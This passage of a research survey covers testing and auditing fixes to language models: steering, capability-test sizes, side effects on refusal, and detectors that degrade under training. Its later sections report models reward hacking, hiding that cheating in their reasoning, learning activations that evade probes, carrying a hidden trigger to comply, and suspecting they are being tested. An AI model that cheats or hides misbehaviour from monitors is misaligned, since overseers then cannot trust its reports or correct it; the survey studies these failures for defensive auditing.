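On Qwen3-8B, Li and Li compared steering against an output-score baseline, which adds a fixed amount to the scores of the possible actions without changing any activations. They used both methods to try to correct 87 cases in which the model called a tool when it should have declined.

| Outcome | Steering | Output-score baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Errors moved to the right action | 38 | 37 |
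| Errors moved to another wrong action | 14 | 21 |
| Target-hit rate | 73% | 64% |
| Net gain, including other kinds of error | 40 | 39 |

The net gains are almost equal, but the baseline produced seven more new errors. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19), so it doesn't show that steering is better. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the baseline corrected more errors than steering (44 compared with 37) but also turned more correct decisions into errors (six compared with one).

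Before running the final tests, Li and Li set ten conditions for claiming a repair. Among other things, the whole 95% interval for the target-hit rate had to lie above 50%, and the overall damage rate could not exceed 5%. Steering also had to beat 59 random directions of the same strength.

| Model | Errors reaching the right action | Target-hit rate | Lower end of 95% interval | Touched right decisions broken | Repair claim |
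|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38 of 52 | 73% | 60% | 0 of 6 | Allowed |
| Qwen3-4B | 37 of 64 | 58% | 46% | 1 of 50 | Denied |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17 of 27 | 63% | 44% | 1 of 11 | Denied |

Steering beat every random direction in all three models, but the data from two of them were too limited to support a repair claim. If the true target-hit rate is 73%, a test needs about 30 errors in which the original action changes to reliably show that the rate exceeds 50%. If the true rate is 58%, it needs about 245. Denying that claim for the two models therefore does not show that steering failed in them.

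The one successful claim is narrow too. Steering touched only six right decisions in Qwen3-8B, so its true touched damage rate could be as high as 39%. To rule out a rate above 5%, it would have to touch at least 59 right decisions without breaking any. When Li and Li removed the probe and steered every decision to call a tool, steering broke 29 of 176 right decisions. The probe thus limited damage mainly by preventing steering on right decisions. The claim also applies only to one kind of error on one benchmark, while steering is running.

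### How large a capability test must be

Tests of general ability also need enough items to detect damage. If a model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy is

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200),

or about 6 points either side. Suppose a developer rejects a fix only if the intervals before and after it do not overlap, as Chen and colleagues did in their study of automated researchers. The measured score then has to fall by about 13 points, from 70% to 57%, before the test rejects the fix. Even if the true drop were 13 points, the test would miss it about half the time.

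Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a real drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm, it is

items = 7.85 × variance of the difference per item ÷ drop².

If the developer treats the two scores as independent, the variance for a drop from 70% to 67% is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33, or 0.431. Detecting the 3-point drop then takes 7.85 × 0.431 ÷ 0.0009, or about 3,760 items.

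A paired test needs fewer because it compares the two versions of the model on each question. Many questions are easy or hard for both versions, and these add random variation to each separate score but none to the difference. Only the answers that change matter, so

variance = share broken + share corrected − drop².

If a fix breaks 6% of all answers and corrects 3%, the variance is 0.089 and the test needs about 780 items.

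| Method of comparison | Items needed to detect a 3-point drop |
|---|---|
| Requiring separate 95% intervals | 6,250 |
| Testing the difference between independent scores | 3,760 |
| Paired test, 10% broken and 7% corrected | 1,475 |
| Paired test, 6% broken and 3% corrected | 780 |

These figures assume that each question is independent and that the model answers it once. Questions about a shared passage are not independent, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the uncertainty on one reading test. When a model's answers vary, asking each question several times can reduce the smallest detectable difference. In Miller's example with 198 questions, ten answers per question reduce it from 13.2 points to 7.5. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for paired tests and for calculating how many items a test needs.

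A paired test shows whether the net change is real, but not whether the damage is acceptable. Phi-3.5's net gain of 55 decisions would easily pass such a test, since 107 corrections against 52 breaks is very unlikely to be chance. Failing to find a significant drop also doesn't show that there was none. A better approach is to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, then require the entire confidence interval for the loss to fall below it.

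The limit on capability loss also affects which fixes are available. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose the steering settings that changed behavior the most within a fixed limit. With a 1% limit, only 37.5% of the settings met the requirements for both behavior and capability. This rose to 72.7% with a 3% limit, and a 5% limit added little more.

A large test can still miss damage if it measures the wrong ability. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false claims. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within about a point of the original, but it followed instructions 5 to 8 points less accurately than a model trained on true claims. In other cases, the largest loss is in knowledge. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty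 lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, because it also steered text that needed no correction. The same method largely preserved capability when the researchers used it to make the model more compassionate.

### Side effects on other safety behavior

As with preventative steering, a fix can change a model's refusals while barely changing its capability scores. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering made jailbreaks more successful, although accuracy on two knowledge tests typically changed by less than 5 points.

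Such side effects are common. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered dozens of behaviors, one at a time, in three models and measured the effect of each on a list of 67 behaviors. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviors they tested showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007.

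Developers sometimes try to predict side effects by checking whether two steering directions are similar. Ong and colleagues found that similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects can depend on which of the two behaviors the developer steers. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A steering direction with little similarity to the refusal direction could still affect refusal, so a developer has to measure refusal directly.

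In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) studied a conflict between truthfulness and refusal. They found a direction for hallucination in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by training a small set of added weights on false answers to TruthfulQA questions, then steered the model the opposite way to make it more truthful. The last two columns show how often harmful requests from two test sets succeeded.

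| Dose toward truthfulness | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The largest dose raised accuracy by about 12 points and the success rate of AdvBench requests by 74 points. Two earlier methods for improving truthfulness also made the model comply with harmful requests more often.

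To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time and measured how this changed the probability of true and false answers. They did the same for refusals and harmful answers. Some of the heads that promoted false answers also promoted refusal, and disabling the 20 heads with the most overlap made harmful requests succeed more often. This is good evidence that the shared heads contribute to refusal, but weaker evidence that they explain the whole trade-off, because the researchers did not report how disabling them affected truthfulness or compare them with 20 random heads.

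A fix can also have the opposite side effect. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that weakening hallucination-linked neurons could strengthen refusal, so the direction of the side effect may depend on which components a fix changes.

### Protecting refusal during training

Mahmoud and colleagues propose separating the two behaviors before fine-tuning. They apply a sparse autoencoder to the output of the shared heads and select the features involved in refusal but not hallucination. At each training step, they remove the part of the update that lies along those features:

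new update = original update − its projection onto the refusal features.

They tested this while fine-tuning on questions that require common sense. In the second test, they added one harmful example to the training data for every ten ordinary ones. Accuracy is the average over seven tasks.

| Training data and method | Accuracy | AdvBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless data, ordinary adapter | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
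| Harmless data, refusal protected | 75.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| With harmful examples, ordinary adapter | 75.4% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| With harmful examples, refusal protected | 73.6% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

Protecting refusal lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points. The benefit was small with harmless data, where successful AdvBench requests fell from about 15 to 3, but large when the data contained harmful examples. With the harmful examples, protecting randomly chosen features instead left 40% of AdvBench requests successful, which suggests that the selected features matter for refusal.

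The paper also claims a 19-point accuracy gain over ordinary fine-tuning of the full model. It reports 56.15% accuracy for that model, but the model's seven task scores average 68.7%, so the gain is about 6 points. The ordinary adapter is the fairer comparison, and it was slightly more accurate than the proposed method.

The protected model also scored 36.5% on one TruthfulQA measure, compared with 34.8% before training and 33.2% with the ordinary adapter. This suggests that a model can keep its refusals without becoming less truthful. However, the researchers did not apply the protection to the truthfulness steering that had caused the original damage, or measure whether the protected model refused more harmless requests.

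### Whether targeted fixes cost less

Small interventions sometimes do little damage. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that modest steering lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.25 points in 11 models. It seems reasonable to expect a fix aimed at a few components to do less damage than one that affects the whole model, but this result doesn't show that a prompt or ordinary training would have lowered scores more for the same effect.

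Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, testing 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. They used each method to make the model express a given concept in its answers, then measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following, bias, truthfulness and refusal. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the best form of prompting without causing more side effects overall. Stronger steering generally caused more damage, and the damage tended to grow when users wrote in a language not used to build the intervention.

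This is good evidence against assuming that steering does less damage. But like AxBench, the study by Yang and colleagues tests adding a concept, not correcting an error whose cause a developer has located. They also used the same layer for most of the steering methods, so they did not test whether a careful diagnosis would reduce the damage.

Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning methods comes closer to answering that question because every method used the same task data. Their own method preserved refusal with little loss of accuracy. But when the data was harmless, SAP, another method designed to protect safety during training, did worse than the ordinary adapter on both accuracy and refusal. Its accuracy averaged 63.3%, and 14% of AdvBench requests succeeded. Aiming a fix at safety-related internals therefore doesn't guarantee that the loss of accuracy will be small. The neuron-level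 tuning for sycophancy described earlier can't answer the question either, because each method in that comparison used different training data.

A fair experiment would start with one diagnosed failure, use shared training examples and random controls, and include a good prompt. The researchers would adjust each method until it corrected the same number of errors on held-out questions, then count how many right answers it made wrong and test other safety behavior. None of these studies included that experiment, so the claim that targeted fixes break less remains unproven.

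## Auditing a fix

A developer can run every test described so far and still give outsiders too little information to check whether the fix works. A customer or regulator usually sees only a summary of the results, chosen by the people who made the fix. Outsiders need a record detailed enough to expose a mistake.

The record should start with the claimed cause, stated narrowly enough that a test could refute it. "The model is too agreeable" fits almost any result, but "these eight attention heads carry the user's opinion into the answer" is false if patching the heads has no effect. The record should then give the evidence for that cause, including experiments that failed to support it, and describe the change precisely enough that someone else can apply and remove it.

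The developer should also write down predictions before running the final tests, as Li and Li did with their conditions for claiming a repair. Otherwise the developer can search through the results until they find a test the fix passes. As controls, the developer tests the unmodified model, a simple prompt, and the same change made to random components. These show how much of the benefit depends on the diagnosis. The record should also list the remaining failures so that customers don't have to discover them.

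### A sample record

This record describes an invented fix for a chat model that caves. All the numbers are made up.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Failure | The model answers 1,000 test questions correctly when the user adds a neutral comment. When the user suggests a wrong answer, it gives up 300 of them (30%). |
| Claimed cause | Eight listed attention heads carry unsupported opinions into the answer. |
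| Evidence | On separate questions, patching these heads reverses 65% of failures. Random sets of eight heads reverse 8% on average. |
| Exact change | A classifier marks opinions that come without a reason, and the eight heads give them a tenth of the usual attention. No weights change. One setting turns the fix off. |
| Predictions, dated before the final tests | (1) Caving falls below 10%. (2) The model accepts at most 3 percentage points fewer reasoned corrections. (3) Caving on open questions falls by at least half. |
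| Results | (1) Confirmed: 30% to 8%. (2) Unresolved: accepted corrections fall from 710 to 690 out of 1,000, with 45 lost and 25 gained. (3) Failed: 34% to 27%. |
| Controls | Same change to random heads: 29% caving. System prompt against unsupported opinions: 19% caving. |
| Remaining failures | Opinions phrased as questions often get past the classifier. Most caving on open questions remains. Nobody has repeated the tests after further fine-tuning. |
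| Access for checkers | The model with the fix on and off, activations from the eight heads, and 500 unused questions that a third party holds. |
| Claim | Suppression of caving on multiple-choice questions. No claim of repair. |

An outsider can learn more from this record than from the headline drop to 8%. The estimated loss of accepted corrections is 2 points, which is within the limit, but the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so the true loss could exceed it. The failed prediction suggests that most caving on open questions depends on a different pathway in the model. The system prompt alone achieves half the improvement, so a customer might reasonably prefer it.

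### How hard each kind of fix is to check

| Fix | What a checker can examine | What stays uncertain | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The full text | Whether the model keeps following it | Delete the text |
| Filter | The rules or classifier, and a log of blocked texts | What it failed to block | Switch it off |
| Steering | The direction, layer and dose | What the direction represents | Switch it off |
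| Fine-tuning | Behavior before and after, and the training data | Which internal process changed | Restore the old weights |

A prompt is easy to audit only if the developer shares it. Outsiders had to rely on a claimed leak of GPT-4o's prompts. An auditor can count a filter's false alarms from its log, but needs a sample of the texts the filter let through to find the harmful ones it missed.

A steering direction is fully specified by a list of numbers, which anyone who has it can add to the same layer at the same strength. Researchers infer its meaning from the examples that produced it, and the label they give it can be too narrow, as in the earlier example of a patient's gender.

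Fine-tuning is the hardest fix to audit because it can change billions of weights by small amounts. Targeted fine-tuning changes fewer weights, but an auditor still has to find out what the changed weights do. The training examples show what the developer rewarded, and tests show how the model now behaves, but neither identifies which process inside the model changed.

### Models that look alike from outside

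Two models can pass the same behavioral tests but differ greatly in how easily someone can make them harmful. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built such pairs in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*. They took three small chat models that refuse harmful requests and trained a second version of each to keep refusing in ordinary use but comply when the researchers added a fixed vector to its activations at one middle layer. The added vector was only 6% of the typical size of an activation there.

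Some terms in the training loss preserved the model's ordinary refusals and kept its token probabilities close to the original model's. Others rewarded harmful answers under the push. Another pulled its middle-layer activations toward those of an openly harmful version, even when the model was about to refuse.

The researchers first observed the models without intervening. The altered versions refused direct requests at least as often as the originals, and a probe trained on each original separated refusals from harmful answers almost perfectly in both versions. The researchers then ran two separate interventions. They searched for the most effective push of the same size for each prompt, and they fine-tuned the models on harmful examples. Each cell below lists the original model's result first and the altered model's second.

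| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests answered | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Answered under a random push | 1% / 0% | 5% / 1% | 12% / 7% |
| Answered under the best push found | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Training steps until 80% compliance, familiar harmful data | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |
| The same, unfamiliar harmful data | 20 / 13.3 | 11.7 / 5 | 18.3 / 5 |

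The search did not use the direction from training, so the altered models were weak to more than one memorized signal. Jiang and colleagues also computed a vulnerability score,

score = fall in harmlessness ÷ log(1 + size of the push),

which was 2.5 to 3.1 times as high in the altered models, although for Qwen the difference was not statistically clear.

These internal measures correctly indicated which version in each pair would break sooner under harmful training, but they did not do so across different models. The original Qwen was by far the easiest of the three originals to push into harmful answers, yet it took the longest to break when trained on the familiar data. The measures therefore look more useful for comparing one model before and after a fix than for ranking unrelated models. The evidence even for that use comes from three pairs, in each of which the researchers had built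 one version to be vulnerable.

The study's evidence against behavioral testing is also weaker than its title suggests. Five of 15 simple jailbreaks worked on the altered Llama, and none worked on the original. Jiang and colleagues attribute this difference to chance, partly because its direction varied between models. But a stronger attack that searches for effective text later succeeded on 13 of 25 requests against the altered Llama and four of 25 against the original. The simple test may have detected a real difference but been too small to establish it.

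The probe had a similar limitation because it read activations from the words of the answer, where an altered model's refusal looks like any other refusal. At the last token of the prompt, the altered models' middle-layer activations were almost identical to the harmful version's. A probe there might have detected the problem, but the researchers knew what to look for because they had made a harmful version to compare with.

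Ordinary training may rarely produce models like these. Jiang and colleagues tested four released models with safety training, and only Qwen2.5-7B responded significantly more to steering than to a random push. It answered 16 of 60 harmful requests under steering and eight under the random push. A version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers answered none under any of the interventions tested, but a stronger internal attack had earlier broken circuit breakers every time.

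Jiang and colleagues recommend auditing a fix with bounded perturbations, steering at several middle layers, and a short run of harmful fine-tuning, in addition to the usual behavioral tests. The three added tests require access to the model's weights. An output filter doesn't replace these tests if the developer plans to release the weights.

### Putting activations into words

A push can reveal a weakness without explaining it. Natural language autoencoders, the tool Anthropic used in its investigation of Mythos 5, offer a possible explanation in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model under study. One learns to write a description of an activation, and the other learns to turn the description back into an activation. Training reduces

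error = average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.

The measure of success is

share explained = 1 − error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation.

The copies first learn from summaries written by another Claude model, which brings the share explained to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8. The training does not directly reward true descriptions. The hope is that a description must contain much of the information in the activation to allow a good reconstruction.

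In one audit, it led researchers to the cause of a problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model used it, as if the model had guessed that the user was not a native English speaker. Researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

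The descriptions can also guide an intervention. In another experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model along the difference between the two. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did with random steering. But its original preference for even numbers was sensitive to small details and did not seem to reproduce through the public interface, so outsiders would struggle to confirm the result.

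The most useful audit finding comes from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), where the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In all 11 tests where researchers made the prompts more realistic, this rate fell or stayed the same. The rates are good for comparing tests, but they do not measure how strongly the model suspects a test. In the blackmail scenario, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's written reasoning, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

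Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave an AI auditor the model described earlier, which Anthropic had trained to please automated scorers. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% with other tools. The autoencoder gave a real advantage, but the auditor using it still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers had also widened an earlier scoring rule to credit evidence from inside the model, which may have favored the autoencoder.

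Access to the right data could help more. When the auditor could search only the pretraining documents, it often found the fictional study behind the model's behavior almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help further. The auditor was less successful when it could also search the later training data, because it mostly searched that data instead.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. Statements about a text's general theme are more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recur across neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. Checkers can compare statements about the text with the text itself, but they have no such check for statements about what the model suspects or intends. The layer also matters, since an autoencoder at a later layer described the test model's individual habits but not their shared motive.

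The tool generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so auditors can apply it only to selected passages when a transcript is longer than about 10,000 tokens. Anthropic has released code and trained autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can use the tool on those models. Auditors should record a description as a hypothesis until a different kind of experiment supports it.

### When a fix spoils the evidence

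An audit depends on signs of the unwanted behavior, such as a remark in the model's reasoning or a high score from a probe. A developer who trains the model to avoid those signs can make them useless, because

failures flagged = actual failures × share that the detector catches.

Suppose a model cheats 100 times and a detector flags 90 of those cases. After training, the detector flags nine. Nine flags could mean either that the model now cheats ten times and the detector still catches 90%, or that the model still cheats 100 times and the detector now catches 9%.

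Experiments with written reasoning showed that this danger is real. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model when a monitor identified reward hacking (cheating for a high score) in its reasoning. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) summarize the lesson in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, writing that such penalties can fail to stop the cheating and can teach the model to obscure its reasoning.

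Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, which could have been mistaken for a large improvement. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

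The 61% measures a change in the words the model used, so the number of openly discussed shortcuts may have fallen much less. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there would have been 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

In a comparable run where the training signal no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the loss of openness, though it doesn't explain why the shortcuts became more common. Auditors who present evidence must therefore state in the record whether anyone used that evidence to train the model.

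### The dispute over training on internal signals

The same concern applies to probes. Critics expect a model trained against a probe to learn activations that the probe misclassifies, leaving the developer with the old behavior and a probe that no longer detects it. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that simple methods fail this way. If a developer removes a concept's direction from each training update while the data still rewards the concept, the model will eventually express it along another direction. But Goodfire argues that better designs avoid this problem by not working against what the training rewards.

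Its main example is the hallucination project described earlier. In that project, the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the model, and the monitoring probes were about as accurate after training as before.

Wong and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for the critics. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems that it could cheat on by rewriting the function that runs the tests. Whenever a probe on the model's activations detected cheating, training applied a penalty. Most runs learned to cheat anyway, in two stages. The model first found forms of cheating that the probe already misread. Its activations then shifted as well, so that the same text produced a lower probe score than it had in the original model:

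drift = probe score from the trained model − probe score from the original model.

The average drift was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A probe trained on examples of this particular cheat stopped the cheating, but the drift was −0.32 when Wong and colleagues used it in runs with the training data in a new order. The detector was deteriorating even though the behavior was good, so a fix that works can still make the evidence less reliable.

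A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it kept working once training began. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real detectors of the same or higher accuracy. Unlike random errors, a real detector's errors follow patterns that a model can learn to exploit.

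These results contradict Goodfire's less directly than they seem to. A frozen copy prevents the model from gaining anything by shifting its activations, which was the second stage in the coding experiment. It does not prevent the first stage, because the model can still learn to write text that the frozen copy misreads. Goodfire's training also did not reward the model for writing claims that escaped the flag, so the model had less incentive to evade the detector than a model penalized each time it is caught.

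Two other studies suggest interpreting probes cautiously after training. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) recovers answers that a model knows but withholds, but the method works as an audit signal only if nobody has trained the model to evade it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe can also fail because of the data used to fit it. Probes fitted only on cases where the model answered as instructed scored near zero when it answered falsely, while those fitted on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases separated true from false perfectly, even in a model that had been rewarded for false answers during training. A drop in a probe's score therefore does not prove that the model has hidden anything.

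Goodfire also proposes keeping some tools out of training. Developers would train with tools that need little compute, such as probes, and test with slower, more expressive ones. This is a sensible precaution, but Goodfire acknowledges that many tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent information, so a model that evades one might partly evade another.

Developers can also use a probe without rewarding the model for a low score. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models on three benchmarks, using a broad definition that includes copying solutions from memory. The paper suggests using probes to pause such runs and to find tasks that are impossible or reward cheating, so developers can repair them before training continues. This creates less pressure on the model to evade the probe than a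 penalty does. But tasks where the probe misses the cheating would stay in training and could keep rewarding it.

Researchers could train copies of one model on the same task, with known answers and many random orderings of the data, to settle the dispute. One group would receive penalties from a probe on its own activations, another from the same probe on a frozen copy, and a third would receive none. The penalties would have to apply to the behavior itself, so that evasion is rewarded equally in the first two groups. At regular snapshots, the researchers would count the true failures and measure the share that the probe detects. They would also refit the probe on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases, and try a different kind of detector that was not used in training.

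If true failures fall in the frozen-copy group while the probe keeps catching the same share of them, Goodfire's design works at least for that task. If the probe's flags fall much faster than failures, the critics are right about that design too. Until someone runs this experiment, a developer who trains on an internal signal should keep a separate detector out of training, save the model from before the fix, and give both the detector and the saved model to outside auditors.
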